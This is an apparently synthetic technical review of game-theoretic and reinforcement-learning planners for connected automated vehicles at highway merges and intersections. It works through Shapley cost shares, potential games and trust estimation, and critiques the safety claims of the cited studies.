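The Boston University controllers ignore the delay that each CAV causes to the cars behind it. One way to count that delay is to let cars form groups that minimise their combined cost. Hang, Lv and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperative Decision Making of Connected Automated Vehicles at Multi-lane Merging Zone*, designed a planner that does this for a ramp joining a highway with two main lanes. A car on the highway can also help by moving into the second lane, if the traffic there makes room.

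The basic scenario has three CAVs. V1 is on the ramp, in lane 3, and must move into lane 2. V2 is in lane 2, almost level with V1, and can speed up, slow down or move to lane 1. V3 is in lane 1 and can only change speed. If V2 moves over for V1, V3 may have to brake, so V1's merge can depend on V3, two lanes away.

### Players, coalitions and shares

A coalitional game consists of a set $N$ of $n$ players and a characteristic function $J$. A coalition is any non-empty subset of the players, from a single car to the grand coalition of all the cars. The characteristic function assigns each coalition a number, here the lowest total cost its members can reach by planning together. Textbooks usually maximise payoffs instead, which only reverses the signs.

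Separate coalitions $S_1,\dots,S_m$ may combine into a larger coalition $H$ if this does not raise the total cost:

$$J(H) \le J(S_1)+\dots+J(S_m).$$

Otherwise $H$ splits up. A lower total can still leave one member worse off, so a second rule protects individuals. Each player $i$ bears a share $Q_i$ of the coalition's cost, and individual rationality requires

$$Q_i \le J(\{i\}).$$

No car may do worse in a coalition than it would alone. The planner starts with the grand coalition of all three cars and checks this condition for each one. If one car leaves, the other two stay together. If two or more leave, every car acts alone.

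This test is a weak form of stability because it considers departures by only one player at a time. *Cooperative Games* (Serrano, 2007) describes a stricter standard called the core, the set of divisions that no group of any size can improve on by leaving. In some games the core is empty. Suppose any two of three cars can save 4 s of delay by cooperating, and all three together can save 5 s. An equal split gives each car 1.67 s, which beats acting alone, but any two cars could leave and share 4 s instead of 3.33 s. No other split works, because satisfying all three pairs would take savings of at least 6 s. Hang and colleagues' planner would keep the three cars together because it doesn't check whether a pair would gain by leaving.

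### The Shapley value

For the shares, Hang and colleagues name the Shapley method, but they give neither its formula nor any shares computed with it. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953. Imagine that the players join one by one in a random order and each pays the cost it adds on arrival. A player's Shapley value is its average payment over all the orders:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[J(S\cup\{i\}) - J(S)\bigr].$$

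The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ arrive before player $i$. The sum includes the empty set, whose cost is zero.

In a small example with three vehicles, we measure each coalition by its total delay. Without cooperating, V1 is delayed by 12 s, V2 by 6 s and V3 by 4 s. V1 and V2 together can cut their combined delay from 18 s to 12 s, while the other two pairs save no time by cooperating. All three together can cut the total from 22 s to 13 s, because V3 can let V2 move over.

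| Order of joining | V1 adds | V2 adds | V3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1, V2, V3 | 12 | 0 | 1 |
| V1, V3, V2 | 12 | −3 | 4 |
| V2, V1, V3 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| V2, V3, V1 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| V3, V1, V2 | 12 | −3 | 4 |
| V3, V2, V1 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| Average | 8 | 2 | 3 |

The shares add up to 13 s, and each car's share is smaller than the delay it would face without cooperating. But the shares need not match the actual delays on the road. Suppose the joint plan delays V1 by 3 s, V2 by 4 s and V3 by 6 s. V3 is then delayed 2 s more than it would be without cooperating. The method therefore needs a way for cars to compensate one another. To reach the Shapley shares here, V1 has to give V3 the equivalent of 3 s and V2 the equivalent of 2 s.

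The Shapley rule is considered fair because, as Serrano explains, Shapley proved that it is the only rule that meets four conditions. The shares add up to the total, players who contribute equally to every coalition get equal shares, a player who contributes nothing gets a share of zero, and when two games are added together, each player's share is the sum of its shares in the two games. The rule also satisfies individual rationality in any game where combining coalitions never raises the total cost. In such a game, adding player $i$ to any coalition raises the total cost by at most $J(\{i\})$, so player $i$'s share, which is an average of these increases, cannot exceed $J(\{i\})$ either. No single car would then have a reason to leave.

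### Counting coalitions

With $n$ vehicles there are $2^n-1$ possible coalitions, and the exact Shapley values generally depend on the cost of every coalition. The number of ways to divide the vehicles into groups, the Bell number, grows even faster.

| Vehicles | Coalitions | Ways to divide them into groups |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 5 |
| 5 | 31 | 52 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 115,975 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | about 52 trillion |

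If solving one coalition's planning problem took a hundredth of a second, solving it for every possible coalition of 20 vehicles would take almost three hours. Rahwan, Michalak and colleagues note in their survey *Coalition Structure Generation* that finding the best division into coalitions is NP-complete even when the cost of each coalition can be looked up. No known method quickly solves every large instance of an NP-complete problem.

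That result assumes that a coalition's value depends only on its members or, as Serrano puts it, that outsiders cannot prevent a coalition from achieving its value. The assumption fails on a road, because V1's cost when it acts alone depends on whether V2 and V3 are cooperating. Rahwan and colleagues explain that, unless a game of this kind has some further structure, only a search through every division into coalitions is sure to find the best one.

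Hang and colleagues limit the number of players and coalitions by grouping cars before the game starts. Neighbouring cars in one lane form a sub-coalition if the gap between them is short and they have the same driving style. Each sub-coalition plays as a single player. There is one player per lane, so the game has three players and seven coalitions, however many cars each group contains. The first car in each group makes the decision, and the others repeat its actions after a delay equal to the gap divided by their speed.

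Other coalitional planners use similar shortcuts. *Toward Cooperative Driving in Mixed Traffic* (2026) treats a batch of vehicles as one player, computes its Shapley value and divides that value among the vehicles. It uses the results to give priority to vehicles with the greatest effect on traffic, instead of dividing a cost. *Stable and Fair Benefit Allocation in Mixed-Energy Truck Platooning* (2025) derives a closed formula for each truck's share in a platoon of electric and fuel-powered trucks, so there is no need to list coalitions.

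### The cost of a manoeuvre

Each car's cost is a weighted sum of three terms:

$$C = w_s C_{\text{safety}} + w_c C_{\text{comfort}} + w_e C_{\text{efficiency}}.$$

The safety term has several parts. One is proportional to $1/(\Delta s^2+\varepsilon)$, so it rises as the gap $\Delta s$ to the car ahead shrinks. The small constant $\varepsilon$ avoids division by zero. Another part adds the square of the closing speed, only while the gap is shrinking. During a lane change, the same two formulas apply to the neighbouring car in the target lane. The safety term also penalises drifting from the lane centre, and it surrounds other cars with a "potential field", a penalty that rises smoothly closer to the vehicle.

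The comfort term is the squared jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), both along the road and across it. The efficiency term is the squared difference between the car's speed and the fastest speed available, which is the lower of the speed limit and the speed of the car ahead.

Hang and colleagues scale the quantities to a common range before they set the weights, which depend on the driving style.

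| Style | Safety | Comfort | Efficiency | Safety weight ÷ efficiency weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.125 |
| Moderate | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Conservative | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 7 |

An aggressive car gives safety one-twentieth as much weight, relative to efficiency, as a moderate car does. A manoeuvre that adds 0.3 to the safety term, removes 0.1 from the efficiency term and leaves comfort unchanged lowers the aggressive car's cost by 0.05 but raises the moderate car's by 0.13. The aggressive car therefore goes ahead, while the moderate car waits.

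### Repeated optimisation over a short horizon

The planner minimises these costs by model predictive control (MPC). It takes the current position, speed and heading of every car and predicts their motion over the next five steps. It uses a "bicycle" model, which treats the two front wheels as one and the two rear wheels as one, and assumes that sideways tyre force is proportional to the slip angle. The planner chooses changes in acceleration and steering for the first two steps, and whether to change lane. It then carries out the beginning of the plan, measures the traffic again and repeats the calculation.

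Each car's objective is the sum of its squared costs over the five predicted steps plus a penalty on large control changes. The coalition determines which objectives the planner minimises together. If all three cars act alone, the planner solves three separate problems. If V1 and V2 cooperate, it minimises the sum of their two objectives and solves V3's problem separately. For the grand coalition, it solves one problem covering all three cars. In every case, the program also limits acceleration to 4 m/s², jerk to 2 m/s³ and speed to 30 m/s.

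A cloud server solves the problem with an evolutionary algorithm, which improves a population of candidate plans by trial and selection. The server then sends each car its decision. In the simulations, a step took 0.06 s on average with three cars and 0.07 s with five. These times are promising, but averages don't show how long the slowest steps took.

### One aggressive car

In the first test, V1, V2 and V3 start almost side by side at 18, 19 and 20 m/s. The cars ahead of them are 50 to 60 m away and drive at 26 m/s. Hang and colleagues compared the grand coalition with each car acting alone, first when all three cars were moderate and then when V1 was aggressive.

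| Car | All moderate: alone | All moderate: grand coalition | V1 aggressive: alone | V1 aggressive: grand coalition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 62,598 | 62,196 | 71,527 | 72,903 |
| V2 | 55,560 | 55,086 | 68,933 | 67,071 |
| V3 | 48,521 | 47,983 | 65,914 | 64,297 |
| Total | 166,679 | 165,265 | 206,374 | 204,271 |

When all three cars have a moderate driving style, cooperation lowers each car's cost, though it lowers the total by less than 1 percent. *How Do Autonomous Vehicles Decide?* cites this result as proof that the grand coalition is superior, but the result depends on the cars having the same driving style. When V1 is aggressive, cooperation lowers the total cost by 1 percent but raises V1's own cost by 1,376 because V1 has to drive more slowly. Hang and colleagues conclude that V1 would not join the coalition.

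That conclusion does not follow from the Shapley method. V2 gains 1,862 and V3 gains 1,617, so together they could make up V1's loss of 1,376 and still have 2,103 left. If pairs of cars saved nothing, the Shapley value would give each car a third of that surplus, and V1's share of the cost would be 70,826, less than its cost of driving alone. The paper reports no costs for pairs in this test, so the true shares are unknown. But V1 leaves only because Hang and colleagues compare its cost on the road with its cost of driving alone, without transfers between cars.

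V1's cost of 71,527 when acting alone is also the wrong figure for deciding whether V1 should leave the coalition, because it comes from a run in which all three cars act alone. Under the planner's rule, V2 and V3 stay together when V1 leaves, and V1's cost next to a cooperating pair could be higher or lower.

A second test had five cars, with V4 close behind V1 on the ramp and V5 close behind V3 in lane 1. When all five were moderate, they formed a grand coalition. V2 slowed down and moved to lane 1, which left V1 and V4 plenty of room. When V3 and V5 were aggressive, they left the coalition and did not let V2 into lane 1. V2 could then only slow down, and V1 and V4 had to speed up to merge ahead of it. When V2 was the only conservative car, the coalition split into three, and V2 braked early and stayed in its lane.

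### Paying for a gap

In *Pay to change lanes*, Lin, Li and Jabari (2019) proposed a scheme in which cars compensate one another for lane changes. A car that wants to change lanes negotiates with the car behind the gap, and each values the time at stake in money. Suppose entering the gap saves the first car time worth 6 cents, and giving way costs the second car time worth 2 cents. If the first car pays the second between 2 and 6 cents, both are better off. In their simulations, such trades benefited both sides and slightly improved traffic flow at medium densities.

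Payment requires a unit that both sides value equally, and the costs in the merging game do not provide one. A second of delay weighs four times as much in an aggressive car's cost as in a moderate car's. V2 and V3 would also be trading away some safety, which Lin and colleagues insist "cannot (and should not) be traded". Their own scheme prices only time, and they recommend it mainly for optional lane changes. V1 has to buy a gap because its lane is ending, so it would be in a weak bargaining position.

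The argument for letting V1 leave is that passengers want different things. Hang and colleagues point out that a family with a baby wants a gentle ride and a commuter wants a fast one, and that many people would not hand control to a central system that ignores the difference. If cooperation is voluntary, a rule guaranteeing that nobody loses by joining gives owners a reason to take part. A planner that only minimises the total cannot guarantee this.

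But the rule measures loss from a baseline that already includes the aggressive car's behaviour. V2 has the same moderate weights in both scenarios, yet its cost when acting alone rises from 55,560 to 68,933 once V1 becomes aggressive. V3's cost rises by 36 percent. Cooperation recovers only a small part of these increases, and any compensation to V1 would go to the car that caused them. The rule therefore protects preferences well but is a poor definition of fairness between road users. It also rewards a passenger who selects the aggressive style without being in a particular hurry. Lin and colleagues assume that cars report their values truthfully and leave untruthful reporting to later research.

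### Partial membership at intersections

Hang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Decision Making for Connected Automated Vehicles at Urban Intersections*, replaced the choice between joining and leaving with partial membership, in what they call a fuzzy coalition. Each car has an aggressiveness $\kappa$ between −1 and 1. It takes part in the grand coalition to the degree

$$p = e^{-\pi\kappa^2}$$

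and pursues its own interest with the remaining $1-p$. A neutral car, with $\kappa=0$, takes part fully. At $\kappa=0.8$ the degree is 13 percent, and at $\kappa=1$ it is 4 percent. The formula ignores the sign of $\kappa$, so a very cautious car takes part as little as a very aggressive one, which is hard to justify. Aggressiveness also sets the weight on safety, $1/(1+e^{2\kappa})$, which falls from 0.5 for a neutral car to 0.12 at $\kappa=1$.

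One simulation had four cars at a crossing without signals. V1 was aggressive ($\kappa=0.8$) and the others were close to neutral. Speeds are root-mean-square averages, and the time to collision is the lowest between V1 and any other car.

| Measure | Each car for itself | Partial membership | Grand coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of all cars | 4.83 m/s | 4.96 m/s | 5.23 m/s |
| Speed of V1 | 6.29 m/s | 6.14 m/s | 6.07 m/s |
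| Lowest time to collision | 1.52 s | 1.70 s | 2.01 s |
| Closest approach | 4.2 m | 4.2 m | 3.7 m |

Compared with the grand coalition, partial membership makes V1 0.07 m/s faster but slows the traffic as a whole by 0.27 m/s, and the three other cars are all slower. Hang and colleagues regard partial membership as a good compromise, but the loss in overall speed is large relative to V1's gain.

With eight cars and ten points of conflict, cars averaged 5.77 m/s under the planner, compared with 4.60 m/s under an earlier method in which cars resolve conflicts without a central manager. The planner took 0.052 s to compute each step, compared with 0.118 s for the earlier method. Much of its computing speed comes from screening, which drops the safety terms for cars that pose little risk. With three cars, screening cut the average computing time from 0.041 s to 0.021 s.

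### What supports the safety claim

Hang and colleagues write that their merging planner guarantees safety, but they prove neither forward invariance nor recursive feasibility. The planner includes safety as a term in the cost and as constraints on the predicted motion.

The cost term cannot rule out a collision. The constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the cost finite even when the gap is zero, so a large enough gain in efficiency can outweigh it. By contrast, the barrier conditions of the Boston controllers forbid any action that violates them, however much it would gain.

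The constraint on the gap is no substitute, because it takes no account of speed or braking distance. The paper prints it as an upper bound of 0.8 m, which the test scenarios violate from the start, since the cars ahead are at least 50 m away. It should presumably be a lower bound, but even then a car travelling at 20 m/s would cover 0.8 m in 0.04 s.

The planning horizon is also short, at five steps. The paper does not give the step length, but its limits on acceleration change (0.1 m/s² per step) and jerk (2 m/s³) agree if a step lasts 0.05 s. The horizon would then be 0.25 s, while a car braking at 4 m/s² from 20 m/s needs 5 s to stop. The average computation time of 0.06 s would also exceed the step length. A short horizon can be enough if every plan must end in a state from which the car can remain safe indefinitely, such as one with a worst-case following distance to the car ahead.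 Such an end condition is a standard way to give MPC recursive feasibility, but the merging planner does not have one.

Grouping also means that when V4 copies V1, the program includes the constraints for V1, V2 and V3 but none for V4, so nothing checks that the space V1 used is still open when V4 arrives. In the five-car test, the positions of V1 and V4 are 6 m apart at 20 m/s, which leaves about a metre between cars 5 m long. At that speed, the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety formula requires about 14 m even if both cars can brake at 8 m/s² and the follower responds in half a second. Cars that brake in unison may be able to drive closer together, but that would need a separate proof.

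Membership can also change during a manoeuvre. V2 may begin to move into lane 1 because V3 has agreed to make room, but leaving the coalition may then lower V3's cost. The planner has no rule that requires V3 to keep to the agreement until V2 has finished.

The intersection planner has a more meaningful constraint, a time to collision of at least 1.5 s, but this does not define a forward invariant set either. A car driving steadily at its top speed of 8 m/s towards a stationary queue 12 m ahead has a time to collision of exactly 1.5 s, so the state is allowed. But the planner limits jerk to 2 m/s³ for comfort, so braking builds up gradually and the car needs about 15 m to stop. Without this limit, braking at 8 m/s² would stop it in 4 m, but another controller would have to detect the emergency and take over.

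If the intersection program has no solution, the algorithm sets the car's participation in the grand coalition to zero and tries again. This helps when the car would lose by cooperating, but not when the safety constraints conflict with the car's braking limits, because those constraints stay the same whether or not the car cooperates.

The remaining evidence comes from simulation. The merging paper covers five scenarios, and its results table lists cost values but not minimum gaps. In the eight-car intersection test, Hang and colleagues infer that safety "can be guaranteed" because distance and time to collision improved for most pairs of cars. The lowest time to collision rose for six of the ten pairs and fell for four, and for two pairs it was within 0.02 s of the limit. These runs show that the planners can produce sensible manoeuvres, but they provide little evidence about rare events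 such as a lost message or a burst tyre, which the scenarios do not include.

Every car in both studies also shares its state and carries out the decision it receives, which a human driver would not do. Hang and colleagues left human drivers to future work. *TGLD* (2025) extends the coalitional approach to human drivers by estimating how much each one trusts the automated car.

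## Game-theoretic planners when some drivers are human

A human driver cannot simply join one of Hang and colleagues' coalitions. The cloud server needs every member's cost function, and a human driver's is unknown. It also needs every member to carry out the joint plan, which a human driver has not agreed to do. Human drivers also don't transmit their intentions to the server. *Autonomous vehicles in mixed-autonomy traffic*, a review, describes how drivers negotiate through changes in speed, turn signals and gestures. These signals are ambiguous, since a driver who slows down near a ramp may be making room or looking for an exit.

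*Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* treats merging as a coalitional game if the cars can communicate and as a non-cooperative game if they cannot. In the non-cooperative game, each driver pursues their own interest, and the automated car has to estimate whether the human will yield. To make that estimate, *TGLD* (July 2025) estimates the human driver's trust, while an adaptive potential game from Tongji University (April 2026) estimates the driver's preferences.

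### Trust in place of an agreement

*TGLD* counts a human driver as a partial member of the coalition. It uses payoffs, which the cars maximise, and gives a coalition the value

$$V=\sum_{k\in A}u_k+\sum_{h\in H}p_h\,u_h,$$

where $A$ is the set of automated cars in the coalition, $H$ is the set of human drivers, $u$ is a member's payoff, and $p_h$ is driver $h$'s estimated trust, between 0 and 1. If two automated cars have payoffs of 5 each and the human has a payoff of 4, the coalition is worth 14 at full trust and 12 at a trust of 0.5.

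When several vehicles are in conflict, the planner splits the problem into lane-changing games between two vehicles. Two automated cars play a cooperative game, in which they can make binding agreements, while an automated car and a human driver play a non-cooperative one. Splitting the problem keeps each game small, but a two-vehicle game cannot represent a human who would yield only if a third car made room.

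The human's payoff combines safety (measured by the time gap between the cars), efficiency (how close the car is to its desired speed) and comfort (jerk):

$$U=(1-\gamma)\lambda_s U_{\text{safe}}+\gamma\lambda_e U_{\text{eff}}+\bigl(1-|1-2\gamma|\bigr)\lambda_c U_{\text{com}}.$$

The $\lambda$ coefficients are fixed, and $\gamma$ depends on the driving style, which the planner infers from the car's trajectory.

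| Style | $\gamma$ | Factor on safety | Factor on efficiency | Factor on comfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Normal | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Defensive | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The automated car's payoff has the same three components plus a reward for behaviour that people are likely to trust. Part of this reward is the probability that the human will respond favourably to the car's move. The planner computes it by assuming that people are more likely, but not certain, to choose responses with higher payoffs. If yielding gives the human a payoff one unit higher than the only alternative, the probability of yielding is 73 percent, and at two units it is 88 percent. The rest of the reward is for predictability and equals the gap between the probabilities of the car's most likely and second most likely actions, so it is small when those probabilities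 are close.

The planner estimates trust by predicting the human's acceleration with a neural network and adding random variation to generate many possible paths. It labels a path "forward" if the human gains enough distance or speed, "backward" if the human drops back enough, and "uncertain" otherwise. Trust starts at 0.5 and then equals the share of paths labelled forward or backward. If 80 of 100 paths are forward, 10 backward and 10 uncertain, trust is 0.9.

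This number measures how predictable the driver is, which is not the same as trust. A driver who is sure to close the gap scores 1, as does a driver who is sure to open it, so the coalition counts the blocking driver's payoff in full.

### Thirty-six drivers in a simulator

*TGLD*'s evaluation used 36 human drivers in a simulator with a 360-degree screen at Tsinghua University in Beijing. A questionnaire had classified 18 of them as aggressive and 18 as defensive. An automated car on a ramp signalled left, and each driver decided whether to let it in. Afterwards the drivers answered questions about trust, and their answers indicated high trust in 21 cases and low trust in 15.

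Among defensive drivers with high trust, the median minimum time gap during the merge was 2.44 s, and the median minimum distance was 21 m. Among those with low trust, the values fell as low as 0.84 s and 13 m. When an aggressive driver had low trust, the automated car slowed down markedly before merging. The study sorts its results by the questionnaire answers but does not compare those answers with the planner's own estimates, which would have directly tested the trust formula.

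Compared with a version that ignored trust, the full planner raised average speeds from 11–13 m/s to 13–15 m/s and reduced the maximum jerk. The smallest time gap did not change significantly. There were no collisions, but with so few drivers this is weak evidence of safety. Even 36 merges in a row without a collision would be compatible with a collision rate of up to 8 percent. The paper describes the method as real-time but reports no computation time per decision.

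### Potential games

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only their own action. If player $i$ has the cost $J_i$, and $a_{-i}$ stands for the actions of all the others, the actions $a^*$ are an equilibrium when

$$J_i(a_i^*,a_{-i}^*)\le J_i(a_i,a_{-i}^*)$$

for every player $i$ and every alternative action $a_i$. The equilibrium is pure if each player picks a definite action instead of choosing at random. Some games have no pure equilibrium. Suppose a merging car can use either of two gaps, and a hostile driver wants to close whichever one it picks. The car switches gaps, the driver follows, and they never settle.

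Potential games rule this out. A game is an exact potential game if there is a single function $F$, the potential, that changes by the same amount as a player's own cost whenever that player alone changes action:

$$J_i(a_i',a_{-i})-J_i(a_i,a_{-i})=F(a_i',a_{-i})-F(a_i,a_{-i}).$$

For example, a CAV on a ramp and a human driver on the highway can each go first or yield. The CAV loses 3 s by yielding, because its lane is ending, and the human loses 1 s. If both go, both must brake hard, which counts as a loss of 10 s for each. If both yield, each loses another 2 s while they sort out who goes. Each cell gives the CAV's loss, the human's loss and the potential.

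| | Human goes first | Human yields |
|---|---|---|
| CAV goes first | 10, 10; potential 10 | 0, 1; potential 1 |
| CAV yields | 3, 0; potential 3 | 5, 3; potential 6 |

The potential is the two costs of yielding plus the cost of the conflict, counted once. If the human goes and the CAV switches from going to yielding, both the CAV's cost and the potential fall from 10 to 3. In the other three switches, the potential also changes by the same amount as the cost to the vehicle that switches.

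The cell with the lowest potential, here 1, must be a pure equilibrium, because a player who could lower their own cost by leaving it would also lower the potential, which is impossible. Step-by-step improvement must also end, because each step lowers the potential, so no combination of actions can recur, and there are only finitely many combinations. For example, suppose both cars start by yielding, at a potential of 6. If the CAV switches first, it goes, the potential drops to 1, and neither player can lower their cost by switching again.

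*Potential Game-Based Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving* (Liu, Kolmanovsky and colleagues, 2022) showed that a driving game has a potential if each driver's cost consists of terms that depend only on their own actions and terms for conflicts between pairs of drivers, and each conflict term is the same for both drivers in the pair. The hostile driver doesn't meet this condition because they gain from the conflict.

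The outcome can depend on the order in which the drivers reconsider. If the human reconsiders first in the example, the process stops with the human going first, at a potential of 3. A planner can avoid this by searching for the lowest potential directly. Liu and colleagues compared the two methods in 5,000 simulated crossings with five vehicles each. The direct search took 0.07 s per decision on average, and step-by-step improvement took 0.24 s. With the direct search, the automated car had no collisions when the other cars played the equilibrium or held their speed. When they accelerated at random, it collided in fewer than 1 percent of crossings. Step-by-step improvement also had no collisions against cars playing the equilibrium, but did notably worse against the other two kinds.

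### Learning what a driver cares about

The adaptive planner in *Toward Cooperative Driving in Mixed Traffic* gives each driver a utility that weights the driver's own progress and comfort by $\alpha$ and conflicts by $\beta$. It measures conflicts by how far apart in time two cars will reach the point where their paths cross. A high $\alpha$ describes an aggressive driver and a high $\beta$ a cautious one.

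In each cycle, the planner computes the best joint action for all the vehicles, which includes a prediction for each human. The CAVs carry out their parts. The planner then compares what each human did with the prediction and adjusts that driver's weights to reduce the difference. If a human keeps accelerating when the planner predicted braking, it raises that driver's weight on progress, and in the next cycle it slows the CAVs in the way. It also updates each vehicle's priority, which depends on its Shapley value.

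In the merging example, step-by-step improvement can stop at a potential of 3 when 1 is available. This contradicts the paper's claim that such improvement ends at the best equilibrium. The paper also claims that ending there effectively prevents deadlocks and collisions.

The adaptive weights can also make a driver's utility and the potential move in opposite directions, because the planner uses the average of two drivers' $\beta$ values for a conflict between them. Suppose one driver has a $\beta$ of 1, the other has 9, and all other weights are 1. By speeding up, the first driver gains 3 in progress and loses 1 in separation. That driver's utility rises by 2, but the potential falls by 2 because it multiplies the separation loss by the average $\beta$ of 5. The planner's best joint action may therefore not be an equilibrium. Dividing each driver's utility by that driver's own $\beta$ would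 fix this without changing anyone's preferences. *α-Potential Games for Decentralized Control of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2025) applies a broader class of games to cars with different objectives.

To save time, the solver also turns the collision constraints into penalties. A large enough gain in other terms of the objective can then outweigh a violation, as in the cost function of Hang and colleagues.

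### Simulated crossings and a field test

The Tongji researchers simulated an intersection without signals, with about eight vehicles in each trial and 100 trials for each share of connected and automated vehicles. According to the project's web page, *Towards Cooperative Driving in Mixed-Traffic*, by Fang, Hang and Sun, they modelled the human drivers by sorting drivers filmed at a Shanghai intersection into aggressive, normal and conservative groups and estimating each group's preferences. The model reproduced the real order in which vehicles crossed in 92 percent of cases.

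A trial succeeded if no vehicles collided and all of them cleared the intersection within 40 s. The "cooperative game" in the table is an earlier method that assumes every driver will cooperate.

| Share of CAVs | Success, adaptive planner | Success without either adaptation | Collisions, adaptive planner | Collisions, cooperative game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37.5% | 93% | 79% | 1% | 9% |
| 50% | 93% | 87% | 1% | 11% |
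| 62.5% | 97% | 88% | 0% | 18% |
| 75% | 97% | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| 87.5% | 99% | 92% | 0% | 9% |
| 100% | 99% | 96% | 0% | 0% |

The cooperative game collides in about one trial in ten when humans are present and never when there are none, as one would expect from its assumption. The adaptive planner has no collisions in 100 trials, though that is still compatible with a true rate of up to 3 percent. The test also suits the adaptive planner, because the simulated humans are players in a game who choose among six actions according to fixed preferences, which does not describe a driver looking at a phone.

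The field test took place at Tongji Small Town, a test site. Each scenario had five to twelve vehicles, but only two or three were real CAVs, and most of the "human" cars were simulated. Safety drivers sat in the real CAVs and could take over at any time.

The paper describes two runs at an intersection in detail. In the first, a start-up's commercial software controlled two CAVs, and an experienced driver drove a third car. All three accelerated for 8 s, braked abruptly at about 10 s and stopped. The human then drove off, but the CAVs remained stopped until their safety drivers intervened at about 24 s and 35 s.

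In the second run, the adaptive planner controlled the two CAVs, and the researchers added three virtual human-driven cars. One of these kept accelerating, contrary to the prediction, so the planner slowed a CAV to let it pass. Every vehicle cleared the intersection. But the human driver's car now had a radio unit that displayed the planner's recommended speed. The driver was free to ignore the recommendation and at first considered accelerating, but then followed it. Because the second run changed both the planner and the information available to the human, it cannot show which change prevented the deadlock.

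The paper does not report the number of runs or any measured computation times. The planner updated its decisions ten times a second, which allows at most 0.1 s for each if they run one after another. The test shows that the system can run on real cars, but it does not show how the system would perform around members of the public, because it involved only one experienced driver at a closed site.

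### Two equilibria and one collision

If the planner has the right costs, no player can gain by deviating alone from an equilibrium, but the players may still not choose it. The merging example has two pure equilibria, one in which the CAV goes first and one in which the human does. The CAV's planner picks the first because it has the lowest potential. If the human assumes that highway traffic has priority, they will act on the second. Both then go, which is the worst outcome in the table. If each expects the other to go, both yield and lose time, much as the three cars did in the first field run.

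The same conflict arises if the planner has the wrong costs for the human driver, even when there is no confusion about which equilibrium to play. If the human is so impatient that yielding feels like a loss of 12 s, they prefer going to yielding even when the CAV also goes.

Adapting to the human helps only if the planner does it fast enough. Suppose the planner predicts that a human will brake at 2 m/s², but the human accelerates at 2 m/s² instead. The predicted position is off by 2 m after one second and 8 m after two, which is more than a car length.

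Liu, Tseng and colleagues (2022), in *Safe and Human-Like Autonomous Driving*, argue that encounters on the road are often too short to learn a driver's costs. Their planner predicts each driver's acceleration from a potential game with typical costs, measures the error in its last prediction, and adds that error to the next one. They also bound how fast the error can grow, using highway data in which 99.9 percent of jerk values lie between −1.47 and 1.07 m/s³. If the predictions change no faster than that, the acceleration error can grow by at most 2.94 m/s² per second, and the position error can reach about 4 m after two seconds and 31 m after four.

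Liu and colleagues prove that the car stays safe throughout the planning horizon if some plan is safe for every error within the limit and the cost function always selects such a plan. The limit on jerk is an assumption about how other drivers behave, although they write that the result assumes no specific behaviour by other drivers. A driver who goes from cruising to braking at 8 m/s² within half a second has a jerk of 16 m/s³, far outside the limit. The proof also does not establish recursive feasibility, as they acknowledge.

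Groups of players can also disrupt an equilibrium by switching strategies together, because the definition considers only one player deviating at a time. Psarou, Descormier and Kucharski (2025), in *Equilibria in Routing Games With Connected Autonomous Vehicles May Not Be Strong*, simulated a small network with adaptive traffic lights. When three automated cars switched routes together, each arrived 2 to 7 s sooner, but average travel time across all vehicles rose by about 30 percent.

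### The cost of caution

The best argument for game-theoretic planners is that a planner which prepares for the worst may never get onto the highway. With weak brakes, the worst-case following distance from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety requires a gap of about 171 m to merge at 30 m/s. Most drivers who see a car coming down a ramp will ease off a little, and a game-theoretic planner can account for that. In the example, once the CAV commits to going, the human's penalty is 1 s for yielding and 10 s for not yielding, so the CAV can use a gap that a worst-case planner would refuse. Liu and colleagues consider both Responsibility-Sensitive Safety and control barrier functions often too conservative, and say the same of some game-based planners. A planner that plays a separate game with each neighbour and then takes the most cautious result can end in deadlock even if every car uses the same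 method.

Barrier functions are not automatically safer, either. Liu, Kolmanovsky and colleagues found that the potential game performed better than a controller based on barrier functions in simulated crossings with drivers who made no effort to avoid a collision. If a barrier condition relies on both drivers to avoid a collision, its guarantee no longer holds when one of them doesn't try.

Even so, the game-theoretic planner gains efficiency by relying on the human to react, and it can cause a crash if the human doesn't. It can limit this risk by committing to the merge late. On a 200 m ramp, a CAV travelling at 20 m/s that can brake at 5 m/s² needs 40 m to stop. It can therefore drive alongside the highway for 160 m, or 8 s, to see whether the human makes room before it has to brake. If the human does not, the CAV has to stop at the end of the ramp and merge from a standstill, which is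 slow and has its own risks.

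## Learned planners in simulation and on a public road

A learned planner needs no cost function for the human drivers it meets, because its behaviour comes from practice in a simulator.

### How a policy learns to merge

In *Deep Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Mixed Traffic*, Chen, Hajidavalloo and colleagues (2021) trained a planner in simulation. Every 0.2 s, each automated car receives the relative position and speed of the five nearest vehicles within 150 m. The policy, a small neural network, turns this observation into probabilities for five actions: move left, move right, carry on, speed up or slow down. During training, the car samples an action from these probabilities, and ordinary controllers convert it into steering and throttle. The simulator then moves every vehicle forward and returns a reward.

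The reward is a weighted sum in which a collision subtracts 200 points. Driving faster adds up to 1 point per step, and waiting near the end of the ramp subtracts up to 4. A time gap above 1.2 s adds points, and a shorter one subtracts them.

Training aims to maximise the return, which adds up the rewards to come and counts later ones for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

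The discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99 here. A second network, the critic, estimates the return $V(o)$ that the car can expect after an observation $o$. Comparing this estimate with what happened gives the advantage of the chosen action:

$$A_t = r_t + \gamma V(o_{t+1}) - V(o_t).$$

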